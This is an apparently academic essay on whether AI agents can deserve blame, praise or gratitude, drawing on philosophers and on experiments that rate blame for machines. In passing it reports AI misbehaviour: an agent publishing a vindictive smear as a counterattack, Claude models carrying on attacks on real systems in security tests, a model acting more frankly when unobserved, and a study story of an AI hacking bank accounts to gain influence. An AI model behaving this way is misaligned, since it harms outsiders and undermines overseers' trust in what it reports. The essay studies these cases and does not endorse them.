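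Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber passes this test. Its designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have acquired one through learning, and then it would have stopped. They add that a dog or a toddler could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so on their account dogs and toddlers are not blameworthy. Anthropic's research gives some support to their claim about machines, because further training made its models' reasoning less biased, so versions of those models that behave better can evidently be made.

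But the test makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend on how easily its designers could have changed it. Two taxis could have the same goals and run people over in the same circumstances, even though the software of one is much harder to alter. It would be strange if only the taxi that is easier to alter were ruthless. How easily the designers could have prevented the death seems more relevant to blaming them than to blaming the taxi.

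The test is also a problem when applied to people. Some readers may suspect that Travis is a psychopath and therefore not blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues answer that many philosophers consider psychopaths blameworthy in the attributability sense. Yet if some psychopaths could never have cared about other people, for reasons as biological as the toddler's, then whatever exempts the toddler exempts them too. Altehenger and colleagues could give up the exemption, and they say that it would not be a serious problem if small children and some animals were blameworthy in this sense. That position is consistent, but people who ask whether a machine is to blame for a smear usually want to know more than whether it is blameworthy in a sense that might also apply to an animal.

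Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object to blaming any robot. They think a robot is like a person who has been manipulated into doing wrong, because engineers give it its goals and values. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be just as ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so, though his history might make it unfair to punish him. Their reply seems right, and it matches what Watson thought about people with terrible upbringings. It also shows how limited the conclusion about Tesber is, because fairness matters a great deal to the kind of blame that calls someone to account.

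Judging Tesber ruthless is still more than reporting a fault. A washing machine that tears clothes is bad at its job, but it isn't sacrificing the clothes for some aim. If Altehenger and colleagues are right about desire, Tesber does have an aim for which it is willing to sacrifice other things, and it may be very good at its job.

### Moral zombies

Véliz would deny that Tesber has a will at all. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a human but has no phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be one. Véliz imagines moral zombies that give to charity, betray their friends and apologise without feeling anything. Such beings could do good and harm, as the weather can, but Véliz argues that they could not be moral agents.

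To act for a moral reason, one has to value something, and Véliz thinks that a being without feelings can't value anything. Its so-called values are items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. Suppose a woman asks a zombie, which has never felt pain, to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it can be responding to the reason she gave. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry a shopper's heavy bags, but the shopper's aching arms would be part of its instructions, not a reason for it to help. Moral agents need not have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but they must have some sense of what pain and pleasure are like.

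In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being without consciousness could have each of four capacities that moral agency seems to require. One is the capacity to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. People can have many of these, such as the belief that Switzerland is a country or the desire for a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any accompanying feeling.

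Moral agents also need moral concepts, and Semler argues that a being could have them without ever having felt pain. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can have the concept of sandpaper and know that it is rough. Similarly, a being that has never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels, and it wouldn't need that to know its obligations.

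Responding to moral reasons involves noticing the morally relevant facts, counting them for or against an action, and being ready to decide differently if the facts were different. The zombie on the woman's foot could do all of this. It could learn that she is in pain, count that against staying where it is, and move for that reason. It would have stayed if she hadn't minded. People often feel moved by a reason, but Semler points out that they can also decide correctly when they feel nothing or when their feelings favor the wrong choice.

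The last capacity is moral understanding, which Semler explains using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. Semler argues that people can do this far beyond their own experience. For example, they can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although nobody knows what it is like to be one.

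Véliz would answer that everyone who understands this about octopuses has felt something, and that a little experience of pain may make the rest of their understanding possible. Semler accepts that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could exist is partly speculative. But Semler asks why a little experience of pain should help anyone understand, for example, what is wrong with disloyalty.

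One possible answer is that a being that had never felt anything would have to take it on trust that suffering matters. It could work out everything that follows from that, but like someone who knows all the rules of a game, it might still not see why anybody plays. That may well be a gap in understanding, but it is less clear that the gap would excuse anything. Suppose such a being can explain why smears are wrong, predicts that a particular smear will humiliate its victim, and publishes it to win an argument. People wouldn't excuse a human bully for never having been humiliated if the bully knew the victim would hate it. Semler therefore has the better case on concepts and reasons, while the question about understanding remains open.

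### Whether current systems respond to moral reasons

Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm and cannot persuade it with good reasons. This no longer describes how machines behave, since people now direct AI agents in plain English and can change what they do by arguing with them. MJ Rathbun posted an apology after people objected to its article, and one of the Claude models in Anthropic's security tests stopped after identifying the systems it was attacking as real. Véliz could still say that arguments are only another kind of instruction to such a machine. No observation of its behaviour could refute this, since a zombie would behave exactly as a person does.

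Semler doesn't claim that any existing system is a moral agent. Semler thinks simple chatbots are not, and that the relevant capacities will be hard to build. The evidence from Anthropic's tests is mixed, since another Claude model usually carried on despite clearer signs that its targets were real, and the one that stopped may have been lucky. A being that responds to moral reasons should stop fairly reliably when it has good evidence that it is harming outsiders. The models seem to respond to such reasons some of the time, as many people do, but less predictably.

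### Feeling the sting of blame

Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, requires consciousness for a different reason, drawn from Strawson's account of responsibility. Madva is answering the philosopher Neil Levy, who argued that zombies can do everything we can, including deliberating and controlling themselves. On Levy's view, if we can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility, so can zombies, and phenomenal consciousness isn't necessary for it.

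Madva thinks this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. On a Strawsonian view, a responsible being must be able to have reactive attitudes, and attitudes such as resentment and guilt are partly feelings. A zombie can shout that it will never forgive someone, but it feels no resentment and feels nothing when others resent it. So we can do a great deal that zombies can't. Madva says that if we knew for certain that someone was a zombie, we should adopt the objective attitude towards them, though it might still be useful to praise and blame them to keep them in line.

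In one of Madva's examples, a man called Zed has brief spells in which he behaves normally but feels nothing. During one spell he tells a close friend, with tears in his eyes, that he is deeply sorry. When the friend finds out, they may feel cheated and want to have the conversation again. Madva doubts that Zed apologised at all.

This is convincing about apologies, which people value partly as signs of remorse, but less so about wrongdoing. Suppose Zed had instead used the spell to write a vindictive smear out of a years-old grudge. His victim probably wouldn't think that the missing feelings excused him. Madva can accept this, because Madva doubts that every blameworthy action requires a particular feeling and mainly claims that a responsible being must be capable of feeling in general. But then we can't learn much from Zed's case about a being that never feels anything.

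Another example is Vera, who behaves like anyone else but feels the pleasure of praise when people blame her and the pain of blame when they praise her. Madva thinks this reduces her responsibility for acting badly. Her case is more relevant to machines because her condition is permanent, but it is also harder to imagine, because it is hard to explain why she learned to avoid blame if it has always felt delightful to her.

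Madva also finds it absurd to blame something wholeheartedly while knowing that it can't feel anything in response. But people blame the dead, knowing that the dead feel nothing. A Strawsonian would have to say that the target must have been capable of such feelings when it acted. Chamberlain meets that condition and the asteroid doesn't, unless panpsychists are right that everything has some degree of consciousness.

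Philosophers disagree about whether any AI agent has feelings. Véliz says there isn't enough evidence that either algorithms or rocks can feel, and suspects that feeling may require a biological body. Altehenger and colleagues consider the question open. If AI agents feel nothing and Madva is right, resentment of MJ Rathbun doesn't fit. Calling the article vindictive could still be correct if a being without feelings can have desires and act on them.

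### Punishing a machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The designers are one candidate, but they built the weapon to make its own choices. The commanding officer is another, but the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible. The third is the weapon itself, which Sparrow rules out because nobody could punish a machine unless it could suffer. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to using such weapons.

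If a robotic weapon could suffer, punishing it might make sense, but armies would have much less reason to use it. They want robots partly to send them into danger in place of soldiers, and a robot that could suffer might deserve as much protection as a soldier.

Sparrow's argument is about punishment, but someone can be blameworthy even when punishment is impossible, as it is for Chamberlain, or undeserved. Altehenger and colleagues also point out that one can call a person cruel while doubting that anyone ever deserves punishment. Some punishments don't depend on suffering, since courts fine companies, which feel nothing. But a company's fine takes money from shareholders who mind losing it, and a machine has no shareholders.

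The argument also applies only to weapons that make their own choices. In August 2026 the New York Times reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three people in Ukraine. In an interview with Jacobin, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous. Its makers had designed it to home in on gas tanks, and whoever launched it had chosen which service station to target. These people are obvious candidates for blame, while the drone seems no more blameworthy than a mine that can tell a tank from a tractor.

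### Holding a machine responsible

A machine that can't suffer might still be able to answer for what it did. Gardner's test requires only some justification or excuse, and language models have made the test much easier for machines to pass. MJ Rathbun's article is full of justifications, and its log contains an explanation of the article as a counterattack.

A machine's explanation of its action may not be connected to what produced the action. One of Anthropic's models, for example, was franker when told that no outsider would see its answer. People also give false or self-serving explanations and remain answerable. But a person who apologises is usually still around to keep the promise that an apology implies. After the agent MJ Rathbun apologised, its operator could have switched it to another company's model the same evening, and it is unclear whether the apology would then have committed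 anything to behaving better.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, looks for general ways of holding very different things responsible. Tigard relies more on the attitudes and practices of the people who hold others responsible than on the inner workings of the machine. For example, people can apply sanctions to change how a system behaves, although Tigard expects these to work less well on systems more intelligent than humans. Tigard admits that this departs from the robust kind of responsibility that people ascribe to one another. This is a sensible account of how to treat a machine that causes harm. But people can also hold a dog responsible in this way, so it doesn't show that the machine is to blame as a person would be.

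Dina Babushkina argues in *Robots to Blame?* (2020) that blaming robots is both irrational and wrong in itself. Babushkina wants to preserve rationally justifiable moral practices as robots take over roles that only persons used to have, and holds that blaming, resenting, forgiving or punishing a robot fails to meet the rational constraints on blame. This is plausible for a robot that has no will and can't understand a reproach, but less so for a system like Tesber if Altehenger and colleagues are right, at least where blame means disapproval without resentment.

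The claim that blaming robots is wrong in itself is harder to defend. Being terrified of a harmless spider is irrational, but it wrongs nobody. Blaming an innocent person is wrong largely because of what it does to that person, and a robot that isn't a moral patient can't be wronged, so the wrong would have to be done to someone else. Véliz warns that if people blame algorithms, those who design and use them will escape the blame they deserve and become more reckless. That is a good reason to be careful about blaming machines in public, but people can often avoid these effects by blaming the makers as well, and the effects have no bearing on whether the machine is blameworthy.

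### The asteroid, the brake and the AI agent

Researchers could settle some of these disputes by testing AI agents further. They could block an agent's usual methods and see whether it still pursues the same goal, or measure how reliably it stops when it learns that it is hurting someone. Such tests would not settle whether moral understanding requires experience, because Véliz and Semler could agree on everything an agent does and still disagree about that. In the table, "AI agent" means a current system built on a language model, such as MJ Rathbun.

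| Condition | Asteroid | Brake | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its conduct can express a good or bad will | No | No, although it has a function | Disputed: it may have desires on the simplest theory, but probably not on the reward theory, and Véliz thinks that desires require feeling |
| It is conscious | No, unless panpsychists are right | No, with the same exception | Disputed, with no agreed test |
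| It has moral concepts | No | No | It uses moral words competently, but some philosophers think that having the concepts requires moral emotions |
| It responds to moral reasons | No | No | Its behaviour does, unreliably; Véliz denies that they are reasons for it |
| It understands why an act is wrong | No | No | It can often explain why, but whether that is enough without experience is disputed |
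| It can answer for what it did | No | No | It can give justifications and excuses, but they may not reflect why it acted |
| Blame can affect it | No | No | Blame can change its behaviour, but whether it can suffer is disputed |

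## Praise, credit and gratitude

People praise things they would never seriously blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* gives artworks, buildings and loyal pets as examples. So a machine might deserve praise even if it could never deserve personal blame. It is unclear how much that would tell us, because people use "praise" for more than one thing.

### Grades and credit

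J. J. C. Smart distinguished two senses of "praise" in his 1961 paper "Free-Will, Praise and Blame". Alm (2007) explains in *On an Apparent Asymmetry in Attitude Desert* that Smart thought praising something usually means grading it, or saying that it does well on some scale. An apple can get a good grade for its flavour and a person for their looks. Smart also mentioned a stronger sense, in which praise is "the opposite of blame", but according to Alm he did not explain it. In *Praise*, Telech describes a sense similar to this stronger one, in which praising a person means giving them credit for something and so implies that they are responsible for it. Praising a mountain or a sunset does not imply responsibility.

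Praise and blame differ partly in vocabulary. English has separate words for giving something a bad grade and for holding someone at fault, but "praise" covers the opposites of both. People criticise a cracked mug, for example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that this is blame. Apart from this difference in vocabulary, praise divides much as blame does. "We stopped in time thanks to the new brakes" gives causal credit, "these are good brakes" is the opposite of a fault report, and "the driver deserves credit for braking so calmly" is the opposite of personal blame.

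Praise and blame aren't perfectly symmetrical. *On the Significance of Praise* gives the example of someone who is tired after work but keeps a promise to meet a friend for drinks. They earn no moral praise for keeping the promise, though they might have earned blame for breaking it. But a person who wades into a pond to save a drowning boy deserves praise, even though they were only doing their duty.

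Giving a machine a good grade can sound like praising its character. Smart (1984) pointed out that "good" in "a good burglar" works differently from "blue" in "a blue flower". A blue flower is blue, but a good burglar is usually a bad citizen. Similarly, someone can call a program a good mathematician without praising its character.

Praise of a machine's work often falls between grading and personal credit. Suppose a program finds a short proof of a theorem for which people had found only long proofs. Someone who calls the proof elegant is grading it, as they might grade an apple. Someone who says the program deserves the credit is also saying that the proof came from the program's own abilities rather than from luck or a user's hint. This doesn't imply that the program made an effort, resisted the temptation to give up or has earned a reward.

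People admire talent that nobody chose to have. In Alm's example, Einstein deserves more admiration than a minor scientist who tried just as hard, even if they differed only in inborn talent. If that is right, a program can deserve admiration for mathematical ability that its developers gave it, without being responsible for how good it is.

### Grateful that, grateful to

Much of mammals' success is probably due to an asteroid that hit the Earth about 66 million years ago and wiped out the dinosaurs, apart from birds. Nobody owes the asteroid gratitude, even though we can say that humans exist thanks to it, just as the homeowner can say that an asteroid is to blame for the loss of the house.

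The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* distinguishes being grateful that something happened from being grateful to someone for doing it. A couple may be grateful that it didn't rain on their wedding day. If a stranger saves someone's life, that person is grateful to the stranger, which seems to involve wanting the stranger to do well or being ready to help them in turn. Humans can be grateful that the asteroid struck, but wishing it well would make no sense.

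Philosophers disagree about whether the first kind is really gratitude, though neither side has to claim that anyone owes the asteroid anything. The encyclopedia describes an emerging consensus that it is only gladness or appreciation. Sean McAleer argues in *Propositional Gratitude* that the first kind is the more basic of the two. Rush reports growing agreement that it is real gratitude but thinks the case needs firmer support.

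McAleer also doubts that a benefactor has to be an agent. He describes a prospector who finds gold on a mountain and claims to be grateful to the mountain. Tony Manela replies that the prospector might just as accurately say that he is glad he found gold there. Karen Bardsley argues more generally that gratitude to a thing can be appropriate if the thing has benefited someone in a way they didn't deserve and the benefit didn't come from an accidental or regrettable feature of it.

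The asteroid seems to fail Bardsley's second condition, because the Earth was in its way by accident. A chatbot that helps someone for free may well meet both conditions, since its developers built it to be helpful. But the brakes of a borrowed car may meet them too, and a driver who feels they owe the brakes something has probably misunderstood what brakes are. Manela's view that Bardsley's conditions justify appreciation and praise, but not gratitude, seems better here.

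If gratitude responds to good will, as Strawson thought resentment responds to ill will, then we owe the asteroid no gratitude. Telech (2026), in *Gratitude's Fitting Growth*, accepts this view but argues that the consequences of a kind act can matter too. In Telech's example, eleven-year-old Tim gets a flute from his aunt Ida. He thanks her, forgets about the flute for years, and later becomes a world-famous flautist. His gratitude to her grows, and Telech thinks this is fitting because Ida's gift expressed hopes for him that his career fulfilled, even though she couldn't have foreseen it. The asteroid had far greater consequences than Ida's gift, but it expressed no hopes for mammals, so Telech's argument doesn't extend to it.

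### Thanking a chatbot

Someone who types "thanks" to a chatbot may just be glad it fixed their spreadsheet, following a habit, or showing that they have no more questions. More than one of these can be true, and none requires the person to think the chatbot meant well.

People can thank or praise someone without having the attitude those words conventionally express. A guest who dislikes a present and resents the giver can still thank them for it. *On the Significance of Praise* describes a teacher who congratulated a student on having more than 17,000 Instagram followers without feeling any admiration. It also imagines a boxer who hates his rival and tells him through gritted teeth that he threw an exceptional punch. The boxer's praise seems genuine because he does think the punch was exceptional. Typing "thanks" to a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the user feels grateful, and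 even weaker evidence that they believe the chatbot has good will.

Some users are probably grateful to a chatbot. One sign would be that they want things to go well for it, and would mind if the company deleted it even if an equally helpful one took its place. Another possible sign would be feeling cheated if they learned that the chatbot's kindness was only a way for its developers to sell subscriptions. Someone who was just glad that the chatbot had fixed a spreadsheet would have no reason to be less glad.

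People can also use praise to influence behaviour. Smart thought that to praise a kind of behaviour is to encourage others to behave that way, and that it might sometimes be right to praise actions one doesn't approve of. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button may be doing something similar if the developers use these ratings in training. Telech objects that an account of praise as encouragement leaves out the praiser's good opinion of the person praised. This omission seems to be an advantage when the account is applied to the thumbs-up button, since the click can influence the chatbot's behaviour whatever the user thinks of the chatbot.

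### Credit for a proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This remark gives Claude causal credit and a high grade, but whether it also gives Claude personal credit is less clear.

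Claude's causal credit is for the later part of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that already worked in a simpler setting, and guided the search to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that left Alpöge in awe. One was the length of the chain of constructions, called theta lifts, that the proof needed. Both contributed to the result, so crediting Claude for these steps takes no credit away from Alpöge for the earlier ones.

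"Outpaced" is also a grade, since it compares how well two mathematicians did. The awe fits this reading, because people also feel awe at mountains. There is excellent evidence that the proof deserves a high grade. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed. A second, independently written checking program also found no errors. These checks would have had the same result if a person had written every line. The proof would get a lower grade for brevity, at about 17 million lines, and Alpöge expected mathematicians to soon simplify it massively.

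The evidence for how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is weaker than the evidence for the proof, because it comes mainly from Alpöge, whose employer sells Claude. But Alpöge also gives up some of the credit for solving the most famous problem in mathematics, which makes the account more believable.

"Outpaced" doesn't imply personal credit, since a car can outpace a runner. Alpöge also writes that "Claude and I have had a great time together", which sounds more like a remark about a colleague, although people say similar things about boats. Rubinstein describes the proof as "found with Anthropic's Claude", but an astronomer can find a comet with a telescope as well as with a colleague. Mowshowitz names Claude first and Rubinstein names Alpöge first, but the order doesn't help much because it could reflect a view about who contributed more.

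Alpöge also named people who deserved praise and wanted them to be proud. It would be odd to want Claude to be proud without thinking that it could feel pride. Someone who gave Claude personal credit might also think that it deserved a reward, or that it would be wronged if a textbook left out its name. A person can accept Alpöge's remark about the finish line without believing either.

The remark may be mainly about Alpöge. *On the Significance of Praise* quotes Adam Smith's view that someone who applauds us for actions we did not perform "applauds not us, but another person", and that we should find such praise more mortifying than criticism. A mathematician who let readers wrongly credit them with the best steps would be accepting this kind of praise. Alpöge could decline it by saying where the steps came from, whether or not Claude can deserve praise.

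### More credit than blame

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested how people divide responsibility between a driver and a simple AI assistant. In the main study, 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an assistant that could give warnings by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. Versions of the story varied in whether the assistant was active and whether the driver crashed or avoided a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

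When there was a crash, participants rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated an active assistant 137 points higher than an inactive one, and the driver 43 points lower if the assistant was active. They considered an active assistant about as responsible as the driver for avoiding a crash, but much less responsible than the driver for having one. Overall, they rated the assistant 86 points more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one, while the gap for the driver was only 3 points. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

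Participants also said that the assistant was a tool. Longin and colleagues see a tension between this belief and the ratings, since people don't usually hold tools responsible. But the two are consistent if participants took "responsible" to mean that the assistant had contributed to the outcome. A warning helps to prevent a crash when it works, but does little to cause one when the driver fails to act on it in time. This would explain why the assistant got more credit than blame and why the driver, whose actions mattered in both stories, did not.

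A follow-up study with 194 participants makes this explanation less certain. It used the same kind of story but removed the label "AI", and participants no longer assigned the warning system a share of the responsibility for a crash. If participants were only judging causes, the label shouldn't have mattered, unless they assumed that an AI system did more than an ordinary one. The follow-up included only crashes, so we don't know whether people would give an ordinary warning system as much credit as an AI one for preventing a crash.

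Smart's distinction offers another explanation. Participants could give the assistant a high grade for a successful warning without treating it as a responsible agent, but might have hesitated to blame it because they reserve blame for people. Alm's account of criticism suggests a similar explanation. In the film *Taxi Driver*, a young cabbie calls an older one's advice dumb, and the older man asks whether he was expecting Bertrand Russell. Alm thinks the older man is objecting to the suggestion that he could have done better with reasonable effort. Criticism usually carries this suggestion because there is little point in criticising people who can't improve. Praise doesn't carry it, so praise is easier to give to a machine.

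The asymmetry seems to fit grading better than personal praise, particularly as participants regarded the assistant as a tool, but it isn't strong evidence. Longin and colleagues point out that people also tend to hold human advisers more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. Since people can give human advisers personal credit, the same asymmetry in ratings of a machine can't show that they are only grading it.

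Different stories could help distinguish between these explanations. In one, a false alarm startles the driver into a crash. If participants held the assistant as responsible for this crash as for preventing one, the original gap probably reflected what the assistant had contributed. If they still gave it more credit than blame, Smart's distinction would seem the better explanation. In another story, a broken sensor sets off the alarm at random, just as a child runs into the road. The alarm would deserve causal credit for saving the child, even though the assistant would deserve a bad grade for its broken sensor.

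## What experiments on blaming machines have found

Most experiments on blaming machines are as hard to interpret as Longin and colleagues' study of the driving assistant. Psychologists usually describe a harm, name the machine and the people involved, and ask participants for a numerical rating. Someone who gives a robot 5 out of 7 for blame may resent it, or may only think that it malfunctioned or caused the harm. The wording of the question therefore greatly affects what an experiment can show.

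In an early experiment, published in 2012, the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had a real humanoid robot misjudge how well participants had done in a game and so deny them a cash prize. Participants held the robot less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than they would have held a vending machine. A vending machine can also cost someone money unfairly, so if participants had only been reporting an error, they should have rated the two machines about equally. But "accountable" can also mean having to explain oneself, so participants may have held the robot more accountable because it could talk.

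### A plate, a rock and a self-driving car

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the asteroid case. They asked 975 people in the United States to rate 26 things, 14 of which were AI systems. The others included a plate, a rock, a river, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw about half of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered questions on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal").

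The score for moral agency combined answers to two of the questions: how morally wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a negative outcome. The plate had the lowest average, at 9.33, and the adult human the highest, at 94.28. Among the AI systems, scores ran from 23.20 for a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner to 54.58 for a Tesla Full Self-Driving car. Every AI system scored above the rock and the river and below the corporation.

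The plate may have scored above zero for reasons other than people thinking plates bear a little moral responsibility. Because the scale starts at zero, careless or playful answers can only raise the plate's average. If nine people in ten answered 0 and the tenth answered 93, the average would be about 9. Some participants may also have taken the question about harming a person to mean how bad it would be if a plate hurt someone. It seems best to treat the plate's score as a rough baseline for objects to which people attribute no moral responsibility. The Roomba's score is not very far above that baseline, but the car's needs some other explanation.

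The car scored about the same as the chimpanzee. Few people think a chimpanzee is as morally responsible for its actions as an adult human, so a score in the fifties probably doesn't mean that participants saw the car as fully responsible. The scores also didn't closely follow how much mind people saw in each system. Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, got the highest score of any AI for planning and self-control, but on moral agency it scored higher than only the Roomba and the board-game program AlphaZero. Ladak and colleagues suggest that participants may have been responding partly to the harm a system could do, since a car can kill people and a program that plays Diplomacy is unlikely to.

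If that is right, the comparison with the rock is less informative than it looks. The description of the rock mentioned its use in construction but nothing about it falling on anyone. An asteroid can do far more damage than a car, so a rating of an asteroid that had just destroyed a house would help show how much the stakes alone can raise the score.

Participants rated ChatGPT no more capable of feeling pleasure or pain than a rock, yet they gave it about as much moral agency as a cat. They were evidently willing to assign some responsibility to something they thought felt almost nothing, which Semler would accept more readily than Madva. But participants who saw more capacity for feeling in an AI system also tended to give it more moral agency, and this mattered about as much as the planning and self-control they saw in it.

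Both questions used the word "morally", so participants were less likely to read them as purely causal than they would a question about plain responsibility. But the questions were about harms that hadn't happened, so participants said what they thought a thing would deserve without having to blame anything. Ladak and colleagues also accept that their questions can't fully separate an AI system from its owners and developers, although a further analysis suggested this probably didn't explain the results.

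### Whether robots get less blame than people

Stuart and Kneer asked about blame directly. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a robot that could make its own decisions, or a subcontracting company, which they chose as a middle case between people and machines. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and in the weather. In a dry season many people fell seriously ill, while in a rainy one the fertilizer was so diluted that nobody did. Each participant read one version and rated how much blame Jarvis deserved, from 1 to 7.

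Stuart and Kneer summarize the result as "relatively similar" blame for the three kinds of agent, while Ladak and colleagues say that the robot got less. Both descriptions are fair. The robot got less blame than the employee or the company in three of the four combinations of knowledge and weather, and in the fourth the difference could easily have been chance. But the gap was small, and by the paper's measure of effect size, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had almost six times as large an effect on blame as whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company.

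Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain saved them, although people often blame a human more when a risk ends in harm than when luck prevents it. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want to find a human who can really answer for the harm, so they blame the robot less. In an earlier draft, they proposed two other explanations. People might blame a robot after a near miss to teach it to be more careful, but blame the humans instead when harm occurs. Or they might blame to make an example of someone, which could deter other people but not other robots.

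The effect may be due to chance and need none of these explanations. It was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when the robot didn't. If the effect is real, a robot that learned from people's blame might learn that near misses are worse than disasters.

The rainy versions also show that participants' ratings can't have been only causal blame. Nobody fell ill in them, so Jarvis caused very little harm, yet participants still blamed the robot. The ratings could have been fault reports, since a robot that knowingly pollutes groundwater is working badly whether or not it then rains. The question asked how much blame Jarvis "deserved", which sounds more personal, but people also say that a bad brake deserves most of the blame for a crash.

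Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people speak metaphorically when they say that a robot knows something. Participants saw four statements on one screen and rated their agreement with each: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If participants were speaking metaphorically, they should have preferred the more cautious statements for the robot. They did not, and the researchers conclude that people literally attribute knowledge to robots.

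This test is weaker than it seems. Participants could agree with all four statements, so they never had to choose between them, and in half of the versions they had already read that Jarvis knew. They also may not have understood the quotation marks to mean "not really". If they had, they should have rejected the statement with quotation marks for the human employee, who plainly did know, but they accepted it about as readily as the plain one.

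Other experiments have had mixed results. In their review of earlier work, Stuart and Kneer describe studies in which people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same accidents. In other studies, people blamed the humans more. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, in which a human and a machine each acted independently in stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and this difference was about the same for machines as for humans.

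Meier and colleagues infer that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as autonomous. But a broken norm can attract attention without anyone making a moral criticism, as with the red wire in Hitchcock and Knobe's experiment. Participants who blamed a norm-breaking machine may only have been picking out a cause, or reporting that the machine had failed to do its job. Adding a defective brake to the same stories would help test this. If participants blamed the brake as much as the machine, the ratings would be weak evidence about moral standards.

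### Following orders

Researchers can learn more by asking about causes and blame separately, as Carro and Lagnado (2026) did in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their stories, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. The researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown orders it to break into the accounts. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses hacking. In a third, he mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI decides that money would increase its own influence. The researchers also swapped the roles in the first two versions, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

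Participants rated the AI and Brown on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less. The table shows the average ratings.

| What happened | AI as cause | Blame for AI | Brown as cause | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking and the AI does it | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
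| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |
| The AI orders the hacking and Brown does it | 56 | 57 | 84 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses hacking | 27 | 26 | 93 | 94 |

In most rows the ratings for cause and blame are within a few points of each other, as one would expect if many participants treated the two questions as nearly the same. The exception is the AI that follows Brown's order, whose blame rating is 15 points lower than its cause rating. There is no similar gap for Brown when he follows the AI's order. Participants seem to have thought that obeying an order partly excuses an AI but doesn't excuse a person.

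Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that carries out instructions as having little autonomy, whereas a human could have refused. Little autonomy would be an ordinary excuse of the kind Strawson described, or perhaps an exemption, and the ratings would then look like personal blame. But people would give much the same ratings if they were only reporting a fault. A system that hacks a bank on request has done what its user asked, while one that robs a bank in response to a vague request for money has gone badly wrong by almost anyone's standard.

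The third row is harder to reconcile with personal blame. An AI that robs a bank to gain influence seems to have a worse will than one that is overzealous in carrying out a request, and people would normally care about that difference in a person. Yet participants blamed the two almost equally. Just over 50 participants read each version, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Some participants may also have thought that robbing a bank is so bad that the motive hardly matters.

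Carro and Lagnado also asked participants to explain their ratings. In a smaller first study of 50 people, 26% of the responses referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to broken norms. Talk of intention is the best sign of personal blame here, because people can report that a brake failed without mentioning intention. But most responses didn't mention it, and such talk can be figurative, as when people say that a car "wants" to pull to the left.

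### Whether people mean the makers

If people who blame a machine are really blaming the company behind it, they should blame the machine less when the company appears in the story. In another version of the bank story, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had failed to run proper safety tests, and had Brown go out for groceries while the AI worked unsupervised. The AI's blame hardly changed, from 74 to 68. Brown's fell from 50 to 36, even though he had now been careless too. The participants seem to have compared Brown with the developer and judged the AI separately.

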